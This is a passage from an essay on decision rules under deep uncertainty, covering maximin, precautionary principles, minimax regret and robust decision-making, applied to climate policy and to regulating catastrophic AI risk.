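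By the same reasoning, maximin rules out the $50 billion precaution that cuts the probability of a $10 trillion disaster by a quarter. If the disaster can still happen after the government has paid, the worst outcome of paying is the disaster plus the bill, which is worse than the disaster alone. Maximin supports paying only if the precaution makes the disaster impossible or less severe, and most real precautions only make a disaster less likely.

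### The conditions Rawls and Gardiner set

Maximin can lead to strange decisions even where a ban would remove a danger completely. Sunstein imagines a new technology that, compared with a ban, would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would require a regulator to ban the technology.

John Rawls, the political philosopher who made the rule famous, did not recommend it for general use. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he used it to defend principles of justice that favour the worst-off, and he called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. He gave three conditions:

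- No reliable probabilities: the chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- Little lost: the chooser "cares very little, if anything" for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- Unacceptable worst case: the other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. Gardiner's example comes close to this, since someone who might be shot for an extra $50 would care little about gaining it.

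In 2006 Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before science has settled whether it will happen. He added that the threat must be realistic. He thought climate change qualified because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy, especially compared with the damage.

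The last step relaxes the condition that little is lost. Rawls's chooser cares little about what he gives up, but people who pay more for energy do want the money. Gardiner claims that their loss is bearable and small compared with a catastrophe. Almost any loss is small compared with human extinction, so if being comparatively small is enough, the condition rules out few precautions against extinction.

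### Sunstein's objections

Read strictly, the little-lost condition risks making the argument for maximin trivial, since people hardly need a theory to see that they should remove a danger of catastrophe when they would lose almost nothing by doing so. Sunstein points out that policy disputes rarely look like this. Governments that followed maximin on climate change would spend enormous sums immediately, raising energy prices and probably causing unemployment and poverty. If they followed it on pandemics, they might have to keep everyone at home indefinitely. Anyone who wants to use maximin to justify a costly precaution therefore has to give up the little-lost condition and find another reason to follow the rule.

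One possible reason comes from justice between generations. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon compares two bad outcomes of climate policy. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people pay for precautions they turn out not to need. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions and make the planet barely habitable. McKinnon argues that justice requires making the worst-off people as well off as possible, whichever generation they belong to, so governments must guard against Methane Nightmare whatever its probability.

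Her argument explains why people might owe a precaution to others even at great cost to themselves. It is weaker when the precaution might fail, because the worst-off could then pay for it and still suffer the disaster it was meant to prevent. Unnecessary spending can also lead to deaths if the money would otherwise have kept poor people alive.

Economists such as Richard Musgrave objected to Rawls on different grounds, arguing that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin, because anyone else would accept a slightly lower guaranteed minimum for the chance of much larger gains. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The other has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Only the first can end in the terrible outcome, so a follower of maximin must take the second, which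 seems absurd.

Sunstein rejects this objection because the example includes probabilities, and the case for maximin applies only to situations without them. A person who avoids a terrible outcome of unknown probability has not shown that she would avoid it at every probability. He accepts that the objection can work under bounded uncertainty, for instance if the chance of the terrible outcome is known to lie between 0.02% and 0.05%.

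His reply is sound, but maximin still fails in his own technology example, which contains no probabilities. It fails because a regulator who applies it considers only which worst case is worse, not how much worse it is or what would be lost by avoiding it. Sunstein's remedy is a rough cost-benefit analysis of following maximin, in which regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much they lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions without probabilities.

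Sunstein also concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare". Regulators can often estimate a probability from past cases or at least give a range, such as 1% to 5%. But he says that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them. He suggests that horrific harm from AI within 50 years may be such a case, since he sees no basis for choosing among probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%.

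In the dispute over p(doom), Narayanan and Kapoor's attack on the estimates, if it succeeds, helps to satisfy maximin's condition that there are no reliable probabilities. An advocate who confidently puts the risk at 10% or 90% cannot also claim that the probability is unknown, and has to argue from expected value instead. Critics of the estimates still have good replies to maximin, but those replies need to be about the costs of precaution or the plausibility of the threat.

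Following maximin when there are many threats could impoverish a society, even if each precaution looked affordable on its own. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with as many lesser hazards whose known probabilities run from 1% to 90%. Removing any one hazard is expensive. Under maximin, the society should spend heavily on every possible catastrophe, but paying to remove even one might leave nothing for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening.

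Precautions can also create dangers. If a government bans a technology that would have helped to stop a deadly pandemic, the worst case under the ban may be as bad as the worst case without it, and maximin no longer clearly favours the ban. A strict ban on genetically modified food could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. A full application of maximin has to include the harms a precaution could cause, even if nobody can say how likely they are.

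### Would restricting AI cost little?

Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Whether a particular restriction meets the little-lost condition depends on what it prohibits. Requiring companies to test models before release, or to report dangerous incidents, may cost them little relative to their earnings. A permanent worldwide ban on more capable systems would give up whatever those systems could have done for medicine and living standards. A temporary halt would postpone most of these gains, but anyone who died waiting for a treatment would never benefit.

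Another difficulty is that Rawls's chooser is sure of a minimum if he follows maximin, whereas a testing requirement guarantees none, since a dangerous system could pass the tests. A worldwide ban might guarantee one, but only if every country complied and nobody built the systems in secret. The measures that give up little meet the little-lost condition but don't guarantee safety, while those that come closest to a guarantee give up much more. Rawls's conditions therefore support neither kind of measure very well, though either could still be good policy.

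A supporter of a ban could answer that the benefits of AI are worth nothing if it causes human extinction. That is true, but if AI would not have caused extinction, the ban would give up real benefits, and under pure uncertainty nobody can say which case is more likely.

The economist Jonathan Aldred offers a better defence, interpreting the little-lost condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. Someone who thinks of extinction this way may care a great deal about new medicines and still refuse to risk extinction for them. An effective ban would then meet the condition, but only for people who accept that no benefit could compensate for the risk.

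Earlier attempts to apply Rawls's conditions give reason for caution. Gardiner considered genetically modified crops a good case for maximin, alongside climate change. The social theorist Jon Elster argued in 1983 that maximin was the right rule for nuclear power, where the alternatives had equally good best outcomes. Sunstein says both examples now "look badly out of date", though he thinks the general ideas survive. Elster dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options", and Sunstein asks what probability judgment was implicit in that dismissal.

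His question matters for AI because the little-lost condition requires a forecast of what a technology and its substitutes will be worth. People who say they know nothing about the probability of disaster may still be making confident guesses about the benefits, also without error bars. People who predict enormous benefits from AI may be doing the same.

### Weak and strong precautionary principles

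Maximin is only one way to make the precautionary principle precise, and official versions are looser. In weak versions, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In strong versions, uncertain threats require action. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists produced a well-known one at the 1998 Wingspread conference. They wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof.

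Critics call the weak principle empty, because a government could accept it and never take a precaution. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that it still limits which decision rules a government may use. The principle at least rules out the view that a warning without error bars deserves no response. But an official who considers the warning and decides that the precaution costs too much has not violated the principle.

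The strong principle requires action, but it may require too much. Sunstein argues in an earlier essay, *Precautions & nature*, that its strongest forms are incoherent. If any possible risk to health, safety or the environment requires regulation, and regulation also carries such risks, the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating.

The economist Alan Randall, whose reply to Sunstein is described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks Sunstein is attacking a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. With asbestos, for example, regulators waited for proof of a link to lung disease and got it too late to prevent severe damage. Randall accepts that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat. But applying that test requires comparing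 the danger the precaution reduces with the danger it creates. Knowing only that it lowers one risk and raises another is not enough, just as Manski's doctor could not choose between two treatments from directions alone.

### Peterson's theorems and the refusal to trade

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no version of the precautionary principle can reasonably guide decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes. He gives two proofs, each showing that a version of the principle conflicts with other requirements on rational choice. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends both proofs to cases in which people can't compare all the probabilities or values involved.

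One proof shows that a principle with two clauses conflicts with a requirement called covariance. Under the principle, people should reject an option if it is more likely than another to lead to catastrophe, and if the two are equally likely to do so, neither is better. Under covariance, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better, other things being equal.

Suppose two policies each have a 90% chance of going well. Policy A has a 7% chance of destroying a city and a 3% chance of destroying a country. Policy B has a 3% chance of destroying the city and a 7% chance of destroying the country. Both have a 10% chance of catastrophe, so under the precautionary principle neither is better. But A is less likely to cause the worse catastrophe, so under covariance A is better.

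A defender can avoid this contradiction by dropping the clause about ties, and Stewart acknowledges that some might. They could, for example, choose the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and use expected value to decide between options that tie.

Under the remaining clause, people should reject whichever option is more likely to lead to catastrophe. This is almost exactly the disputed premise of the argument for costly precaution, since it makes knowing which option is riskier enough to reject that option, without knowing how much riskier it is. The clause is also extremely demanding, because it allows no benefit to justify even the smallest increase in the chance of catastrophe.

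Peterson's other proof uses a milder principle. It requires people to reject the more dangerous option only if the possible catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the option is *sufficiently* more likely to cause one. This conflicts with what Peterson calls the Archimedean condition, which requires that there be some rate at which people may exchange ordinary benefits for safety. If a change makes a good outcome more likely at the expense of an even better one, some non-negligible cut in the chance of catastrophe must exactly make up for the loss.

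Peterson also assumed that people can rank all their options and that they respect dominance, meaning that an option is not worse than another if it does at least as well in every state. Boyer‐Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that these proofs do not cover the cases for which people want the principle, where the uncertainty is severe and people may be unable to compare a catastrophe with ordinary gains at all. Steel added that nobody could say, except arbitrarily, which change in the chance of catastrophe would exactly offset a given benefit. Peterson replied to Boyer‐Kassem, but Boyer‐Kassem (2017) maintained in a rejoinder that nobody had yet shown the principle to be incoherent.

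Stewart drops the assumptions that these critics attacked, namely the complete ranking, dominance and the exact offset, and he lets some events be incomparable in likelihood. His trade-off condition still contradicts the milder principle, though it requires only one pair of options with the same possible outcomes. Exactly one of those outcomes must be catastrophic, and none can be negligibly unlikely. One option must be sufficiently more likely than the other to cause the catastrophe, and the chooser must still be permitted to take the riskier option.

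The contradiction is unsurprising, because Stewart's trade-off condition comes close to denying the principle. It can't show whether people should abandon the condition or the principle, but it shows that defenders of the principle cannot avoid the contradiction by appealing to deep uncertainty or incomparable values. To keep the principle, they have to drop the condition and hold that no benefit can ever compensate for a sufficiently larger chance of catastrophe.

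Such a refusal is implausible for most fatal risks. Few people would call a patient irrational for accepting a 2% chance of dying in an operation to end constant pain. The refusal is more plausible for human extinction, and it fits Aldred's reading of the little-lost condition.

Even then, a directional claim is not enough to apply the milder principle. Applying it requires a lower bound on how much more likely one option is to cause a catastrophe, and another on the probability of the catastrophe itself, to show that both exceed the principle's thresholds. If the principle dropped these thresholds, a directional claim would be enough, but even the slightest increase in the risk of catastrophe would then outweigh any benefit.

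Stewart suggests a compromise for people who can give a set of probabilities but can't narrow it to one. They first keep only the options that are best under at least one probability in the set. From these, they choose the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.

Suppose the chance of the $10 trillion disaster lies between 1% and 5%, and the $50 billion precaution is known to remove a quarter of that chance. At 1%, not paying is better, because the expected loss is $100 billion without the precaution and $125 billion with it, including its price. At 5%, paying is better, because the expected loss is $500 billion without the precaution and $425 billion with it. Neither option is better throughout the range, so the first stage eliminates neither, and the second selects paying because its largest expected loss is smaller. If the chance were at most 1.5%, not paying would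 be better throughout the range, and the first stage would eliminate the precaution.

Now suppose we know only that the precaution removes some of the risk, anywhere from almost none to a quarter. At a 5% chance of disaster, a nearly useless precaution leaves an expected loss of almost $550 billion, including its cost, compared with $500 billion if the government does nothing, so the government should not take the precaution. Stewart's compromise can justify a costly precaution when there is a range for the risk and good evidence that the precaution works, but not when only the direction is known.

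### Does international law require precaution?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. It starts from the claim that the probability of extinction through AI is uncertain but not zero. It then argues that precaution is a general principle of international law, that the principle now extends beyond the environment to health and dangerous technologies, and that states must apply it when they protect the right to life.

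The precautionary principle has some support from international courts. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' duty of due diligence, which it held applies even where scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2024, the tribunal advised that states must apply the precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. Druzin and his co-authors also recall that small island states refused to wait for conclusive evidence of climate change in the 1990s because, as their representative put it, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

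Druzin and colleagues also cite contrary authorities. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst confines the principle to the environment. On a weaker interpretation, precaution gives states a justification for regulating but does not oblige them to. Druzin and colleagues would like AI developers to prove that their products are safe before selling them, but acknowledge that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach.

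Druzin and colleagues cite Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) to answer critics who say that the benefits of AI outweigh a speculative risk. Sunstein proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Under this principle, regulators should allow a large margin of safety and choose the least costly means of achieving it. Druzin and colleagues say that the principle would justify regulating AI, and they read Sunstein as requiring cost-effectiveness, but not cost-benefit analysis, in such cases.

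Sunstein's later essay supports only part of this. He still thinks that when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting is imprudent, "it is reasonable to take strong protective measures", and he names AI as an example. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". But he calls these measures reasonable, not obligatory, and leaves open whether rationality forbids, permits or requires maximin. He also wants regulators to weigh, at least roughly, what they would lose by eliminating the worst case, including possibly miraculous benefits. Druzin and colleagues can therefore cite him for the view that states may restrict AI without knowing the probability of catastrophe, but not that they must do so regardless of the benefits lost.

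Cost-effectiveness also cannot settle how much to spend on precaution, because it identifies the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety but not which level to aim for. A state that accepted the duty to take precautions could spend $5 billion or $500 billion and claim either way that it had chosen the cheapest means to its goal.

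## Minimax regret and the cost of being wrong either way

In a 1951 paper, the statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic". As Manski recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Savage objected that people who follow it may keep acting as if they knew nothing, however much evidence they collect. Savage's paper also introduced minimax regret, which likewise needs no probabilities but counts the losses from unnecessary caution as well as those from disaster.

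An option's regret in a given state of the world is the gap between what it yields there and what the best available option would have yielded. A decision-maker following the minimax regret rule finds each option's largest possible regret and chooses the option for which it is smallest. Manski uses "regret" to mean how much worse a decision is because the decision-maker did not know the true state, rather than a feeling.

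Sunstein's imaginary technology, which a follower of maximin would ban, shows how the two rules differ:

| | Technology turns out well | Technology turns out badly | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban it | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2 billion |
| Allow it | +$2 billion | −$10 million | −$10 million | $10 million |

A regulator who follows minimax regret instead compares the largest possible regret from each choice and allows the technology, because a mistaken ban would cause 200 times as much regret as a mistaken approval.

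Minimax regret can also favour a precaution that maximin rejects. In Hansson's example of the dying lake, doing nothing has a regret of 7 if the chemical would have worked, because losing the lake (-12) is that much worse than harming the animals (-5). Adding the chemical has a regret of at most 5, the harm to the animals when it turns out to be unnecessary or useless. Someone who follows minimax regret therefore adds it.

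Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners like minimax regret. If every option does terribly in one scenario, planners who follow maximin have to choose based on tiny differences within that scenario, even if the choice matters far more in the others. Public bodies also want a clear procedure that nobody can accuse of favouring particular firms, and with minimax regret they don't have to defend a set of probabilities. Britain's National Grid uses the rule, which it calls "least worst regret", to decide each year which reinforcements to the electricity network to start.

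### The midpoint rule

Manski has worked out what minimax regret implies for a choice between two options when one of them removes the harm entirely. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) presents the result for a doctor who can either watch a patient or treat the patient aggressively, for example, by surgically removing a possibly malignant tumour when surgery always eliminates any cancer. The doctor knows only that the probability of illness lies between two bounds. The same reasoning applies to a government considering a precaution that would certainly prevent a disaster.

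Count the loss from the disaster as 1, and let c be the cost of the precaution as a share of that loss. Since the precaution works completely, c is also the break-even probability. Let p be the true probability of disaster, which lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l below c and u above it. (If both bounds were on the same side of c, the government could decide without any special rule.)

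Waiting has an expected loss of p, while the precaution costs c whatever p is. If p is above c, the government should have taken the precaution, and waiting has a regret of p − c. This is greatest when p is at its upper bound:

largest regret of waiting = u − c.

If p is below c, the government should have waited, and the precaution has a regret of c − p. This is greatest when p is at its lower bound:

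largest regret of precaution = c − l.

The precaution has the smaller of these when c − l < u − c, which rearranges to

(l + u) / 2 > c.

The government should therefore take the precaution if the midpoint of the bounds is above the break-even probability.

Suppose the precaution costs $200 billion and would prevent a $10 trillion disaster, so that c is 2%. If the probability of disaster is between 0 and 10%, the largest regret from waiting is 8 percentage points, or $800 billion, and the largest regret from paying is 2 points, or $200 billion. Under minimax regret, the government should therefore pay. If the probability is between 0 and 3%, the largest regret from waiting falls to 1 point, or $100 billion, while the largest regret from paying is still 2 points, so the government should wait. Under maximin it would pay in both cases, because the largest expected loss from waiting is 10% in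 the first case and 3% in the second, both above the 2% cost.

These regrets compare the government's choice with what it would have chosen if it had known the probability. The answer changes if the comparison is with what it would have chosen if it had known whether the disaster would happen. Waiting then has a regret of 98 points if the disaster happens, and the precaution has a regret of 2 points if it doesn't. On that basis the government would pay any price below half the loss, even if experts had shown that the probability was under 3%. Evidence about the probability can affect the decision only if the states under consideration are possible probabilities, not just "disaster" and "no disaster".

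The derivation also extends to precautions that may not work, with p replaced by the cut in probability, p × e, where e is the share of the risk that the precaution removes. The government should pay if the midpoint of the bounds on p × e is above c. Take the earlier $50 billion precaution against a $10 trillion disaster that has a 1% to 5% chance of happening, and suppose the precaution removes between almost none and a quarter of that risk. The cut is at most 1.25 percentage points, worth $125 billion, so the largest regret of not paying is $75 billion. The largest regret of paying is just under $50 billion, if the precaution is nearly useless. The government should therefore pay under minimax regret, although it should not under Stewart's compromise, which is based on the worst expected loss. Minimax regret can thus justify a precaution that people know only to be somewhat helpful, provided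 they can defend a high enough upper bound on how much it might help.

### When only the direction is known

A directional claim puts the probability of disaster above zero but sets no upper bound below 1. The midpoint of that range is 50%, so a government that followed the minimax regret rule would pay almost half the loss to prevent the disaster. It would spend nearly $5 trillion to avoid losing $10 trillion, based on a warning that would be equally true if the probability were one in a billion.

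When the lower bound is zero, the rule compares half the upper bound with the cost. For the $200 billion precaution, the upper bound has to be above 4%. An advocate of the precaution only needs to show that a probability of disaster above 4% can't be ruled out, even if the probability is likely to be much lower. The upper bound needs evidence just as the missing error bars would have, because it serves the same purpose.

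Evidence for an upper bound can be scarce even when there are many estimates. If officials treated Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% as bounds on the probability of an AI catastrophe, the midpoint would be 20.5%, and minimax regret would justify spending up to that share of the loss on complete protection. Since the 40% rests on guesses, slightly more pessimistic guesses would have raised the acceptable price by many billions of dollars.

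The midpoint rule also makes it less clear that minimax regret avoids probabilities. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) applies minimax regret to a vote between an existing policy and a new one of uncertain value. It finds that a planner using minimax regret makes the same choice as someone whose average estimate of the new policy's value is the midpoint of its bounds. Likewise, if the chance of disaster could be anywhere from 0 to 1, a government that follows minimax regret acts as if it were 50%. Sunstein's objection to treating unknown possibilities as equally likely seems to apply here too.

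A defender could answer that the government reaches the midpoint by balancing two possible mistakes, without believing that the probability is there. The match with a probability also breaks down when there are more options. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three scenarios in which one option's regret is never above 4, while each of the other two can reach 5. Minimax regret selects the first option, yet no assignment of probabilities to the scenarios would make it the cheapest on average. So the rule does differ from expected value, but people usually argue about a precaution as a choice between two options, where the difference has no effect on what the government does.

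### Taking part of a precaution

Some precautions can be applied to only part of a population. A health service, for example, can give a treatment to some patients and not others, and Manski shows that the minimax-regret choice is then usually to treat only some of them. Treating everyone or no one risks giving the whole population the worse option, whereas treating some ensures that part of the population gets the worse option but limits how many people do.

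Let s be the share of the precaution that the government takes, and assume that both its cost and the protection it gives are proportional to s. If the probability of disaster is at its upper bound, the government should have taken all of it, and the regret is (1 − s) × (u − c). If the probability is at its lower bound, the government should have taken none, and the regret is s × (c − l). Raising s reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

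(1 − s) × (u − c) = s × (c − l).

Solving for s gives

s = (u − c) / (u − l).

With c at 2% and bounds of 0 and 10%, the share is 8/10, or 80%. The largest regret is then 1.6 points, compared with 2 points for the full precaution. With bounds of 0 and 3%, the share is one third, and the largest regret is about 0.67 points, compared with 1 point for waiting. If the upper bound moves from 3.9% to 4.1%, a government that can divide the precaution raises its share only from about 49% to 51%, while one that has to choose all or nothing switches from waiting to paying the full $200 billion. But dividing the precaution makes little difference for a government that knows only the direction of the risk, because with bounds of 0 and 100% it should still take 98% of the precaution.

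The formula works only if protecting part of the population removes a proportional part of the danger. Manski's analysis assumes that treatment is "individualistic", meaning that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. Some precautions against AI come close to meeting this assumption. For example, a regulator worried that diagnostic software will misread scans could require extra testing in a third of hospitals, and patients there would be safer whatever the other hospitals did.

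A halt to the development of more capable systems is different, because a single system might cause the catastrophe. If four out of five leading companies stopped and the fifth continued, the risk might fall by much less than 80%, or hardly at all. Companies could also halt for part of a year, but half the time would not necessarily bring half the protection. Money for safety research is easy to divide, though the first billion dollars might achieve more than the tenth, or might achieve too little to matter without the rest.

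A government could in principle get round this by choosing at random, with an 80% chance of halting development and a 20% chance of letting it continue. Before the draw, its expected regrets would be the same as those of a divided precaution. Afterwards it would have either a full halt or none, and would have to explain to those who opposed the result that it had decided by lottery.

### Options that nobody chooses

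The best-known objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change which of the existing options a person should choose, even if nobody chooses the new one. This happens because regret is measured against the best option available in each state. The statistician Herman Chernoff called the problem very serious in 1954. Rules that avoid it satisfy an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

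The $200 billion precaution can illustrate this. With a probability of disaster between 0 and 3%, the government should wait. Now a contractor offers a defensive shield that would also prevent the disaster but costs $400 billion. If the danger turns out to be at the upper bound, other countries will pay $350 billion for the technology, and the shield's net cost will be only $50 billion. If there is no danger, nobody will buy it. The expected costs at the two ends of the range, in billions of dollars, are:

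| | Cost if probability is 0 | Cost if probability is 3% | Largest regret without shield on offer | Largest regret with shield on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 300 | 100 | 250 |
| Take the precaution | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Buy the shield | 400 | 50 | – | 400 |

The shield has by far the largest regret, so the government won't buy it. But the shield would have been such a bargain in a dangerous world that having it as an option makes the regret of waiting much larger, and the government switches to the precaution.

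Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is cheaper than all the others in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a specially designed new option. A firm competing for a public contract could exploit this by submitting a second bid that it expects to lose. Anderson and Zachary also show that people who use minimax regret to compare three options two at a time can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

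Minimax regret can give different answers depending on whether a government considers precautions separately or together. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, each of two projects wastes 3 units in the first scenario, while leaving it out loses 4 units in the second. An agency responsible for only one project should go ahead, since 3 is less than 4, so two such agencies would carry out both projects. A single agency responsible for both would carry out only one, because its largest regret is 6 if it does both, 8 if it does neither, and 4 if it does exactly one.

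*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, treats violations of this kind as a good reason to reject minimax regret. It favors a rule that takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes, though someone must then choose how much weight the worst outcome gets. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski replies that Chernoff never explained why a reasonable rule must satisfy the axiom. He cares whether violating it leads to worse results, and he points out that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option does at least as well in every state and better in some.

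Manski's reply answers the charge of irrationality well but doesn't deal with manipulation, since the government in the shield example made a defensible choice both times and the contractor still changed it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out a weaker axiom that minimax regret satisfies and that offers some protection. Under this axiom, adding options that are never strictly the best in any state doesn't change the choice among the others. A decoy therefore works only if it would be strictly the best option in some state. Officials can ask whether the contractor's story about foreign buyers is true. If it is, the shield is relevant, because waiting would mean giving up a real opportunity.

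### Which states are on the list

Manipulation of the list of states, known as the state space, is harder to guard against. Anderson and Zachary observe that planners who use minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They prove that, under certain conditions on the costs, a planner choosing a single quantity such as a budget could reach the same answer from at most two of the listed scenarios. Adding scenarios between the extremes usually doesn't change the answer, but adding a scenario beyond them can change it. A government that has considered probabilities from 0 to 3% will switch from waiting to paying if it adds the possibility of 10%.

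The climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses minimax regret to choose an emissions policy across different model structures. It also tries minimising the average regret. Averaging makes the choice less dependent on any one model, but it amounts to giving every model the same probability.

Anderson and Zachary suggest ranking scenarios by likelihood instead. Planners might say, for example, that an extreme scenario is no more likely than a central one. They would then choose the option with the smallest maximum expected regret across all the probabilities consistent with that ranking. If the 10% scenario in the example is no more likely than the 3% scenario, the maximum expected regret of waiting falls from 8 points to 4.5. The government should still pay, but a single extreme scenario has much less influence on the decision.

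Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that decision theory requires the decision-maker to specify the state space in advance and covers only "known unknowns". In their November 2026 paper, they say the theory gives no guidance on how to do this. The theory treats possibility as binary, so a state is either fully counted or ignored. They propose giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, the degrees needn't add up to one, so a decision-maker can raise one without lowering the others.

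In Dominitz and Manski's version of minimax regret, the decision-maker multiplies each regret by the state's degree of membership and then compares the largest weighted regret of each option. Suppose officials give full membership to probabilities of disaster from 0 to 3% and a membership of 0.2 to those between 3% and 10%. The largest weighted regret of waiting is then 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 points, compared with 2 points for the precaution, so they should wait. If they raise the membership of the higher probabilities to 0.3, the weighted regret of waiting rises to 2.4 points and they should take the precaution. The choice changes at a membership of 0.25. The proposal lets officials take an extreme possibility seriously without letting it determine the choice by itself, but they now have to defend a number that is at least as hard to check as a probability. Dominitz and Manski plan to study how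 people would choose such numbers in practice.

### Surprises that nobody has listed

Dominitz and Manski also add a residual state to cover whatever the decision-maker has failed to imagine. In their example from monetary policy, two economists modelled the beliefs of the US Federal Reserve from 1960 onwards. To do so, they had to assume that at the end of 1959 the Fed gave a 1% probability to each of two economic theories that nobody had yet developed. Dominitz and Manski think those theories belonged in the residual state. They likewise suggest that every existing climate model may be somewhat inaccurate.

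Nobody knows what would happen in the residual state, so a decision-maker can include it only by assuming limits on how much it could matter. Dominitz and Manski bound how much better one option would be than the other in that state. They use these bounds to restate a version of the precautionary principle that the economists Grant and Quiggin described in 2013. It applies to a choice between an option whose consequences are well understood and one whose consequences depend heavily on things nobody has foreseen. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will make the less understood option look better than it is.

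In the restatement, the safe option would do better than the risky one in the residual state by at least some minimum, which is zero or more, and at most some large maximum. Under their version of minimax regret, the decision-maker should choose the safe option if

membership of residual state × maximum advantage > largest weighted regret of the safe option in the listed states.

In the case with bounds of 0 and 3%, all with full membership, the right-hand side is 2 points, or $200 billion. If officials give the residual state a membership of 0.1, they should take the precaution only if an unforeseen development could make waiting more than $2 trillion worse than acting. With a membership of 0.01, the figure is $20 trillion, twice the loss from the disaster that originally worried them. The principle now depends on how bad surprises can be, and somebody still has to supply the figures. Dominitz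 and Manski admit that a decision-maker may find it difficult to assign the residual state any degree of membership.

The decision rule combined with the residual state also matters. Dominitz and Manski's weighted version of expected value supports the safe option for certain only if even the mildest surprise, multiplied by the residual state's membership, outweighs the risky option's advantage in the listed states. Under minimax regret, an advocate of precaution has to defend a figure for the worst surprise, which is easier to make large and harder to refute.

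The restatement also assumes that surprises count against waiting. That assumption is itself a directional claim, and it may be false, since precautions can also bring unforeseen harms. If surprises could make either option worse than the other by the same amount, and that amount exceeds any regret in the listed states, both options have the same largest regret and the rule favours neither.

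## Robust decision-making across many models

Under minimax regret, a single extreme scenario can decide whether a government pays for a precaution. Robust decision-making spreads that influence over many scenarios. Analysts test each policy in hundreds or even millions of simulated futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. The RAND Corporation book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out the method as a way to make decisions under "deep uncertainty", in which analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how the system works, how likely its key variables are to take different values, or how to value the outcomes.

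### How the method works

Analysts start by listing the candidate policies, the uncertain factors that the decision-maker can't control, and the standards for judging the results. They then write a program that calculates the results of each policy in a given future. A future is one combination of assumptions, such as fast economic growth with slow progress in clean technology. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters, because analysts can delete an implausible future later.

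The analysts run the policies across these futures and map where each does well or badly. When a policy looks promising, they have the computer search for futures in which it fails. They revise the policy to deal with those failures, or add a new policy, and run the tests again. Participants can suggest surprises to add to the program. Decision-makers end up with a policy that works in most of the futures and a description of the futures in which it fails.

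Lempert and colleagues call a policy robust if its regret is small in a wide range of futures and by several standards. They can still choose a policy whose regret is very large in a few futures, unlike under minimax regret, which ranks policies only by their largest regret. Analysts sometimes divide regret by the best available result, because missing out on $100 matters more to someone who could have made $200 than to someone who could have made $1 million.

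Another way to measure success is to set a fixed floor, such as a minimum income per person, and count the futures in which a policy stays above it. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) uses a third definition, which is giving up a little expected performance for much better results in the worst cases. That definition requires probabilities to calculate expected performance.

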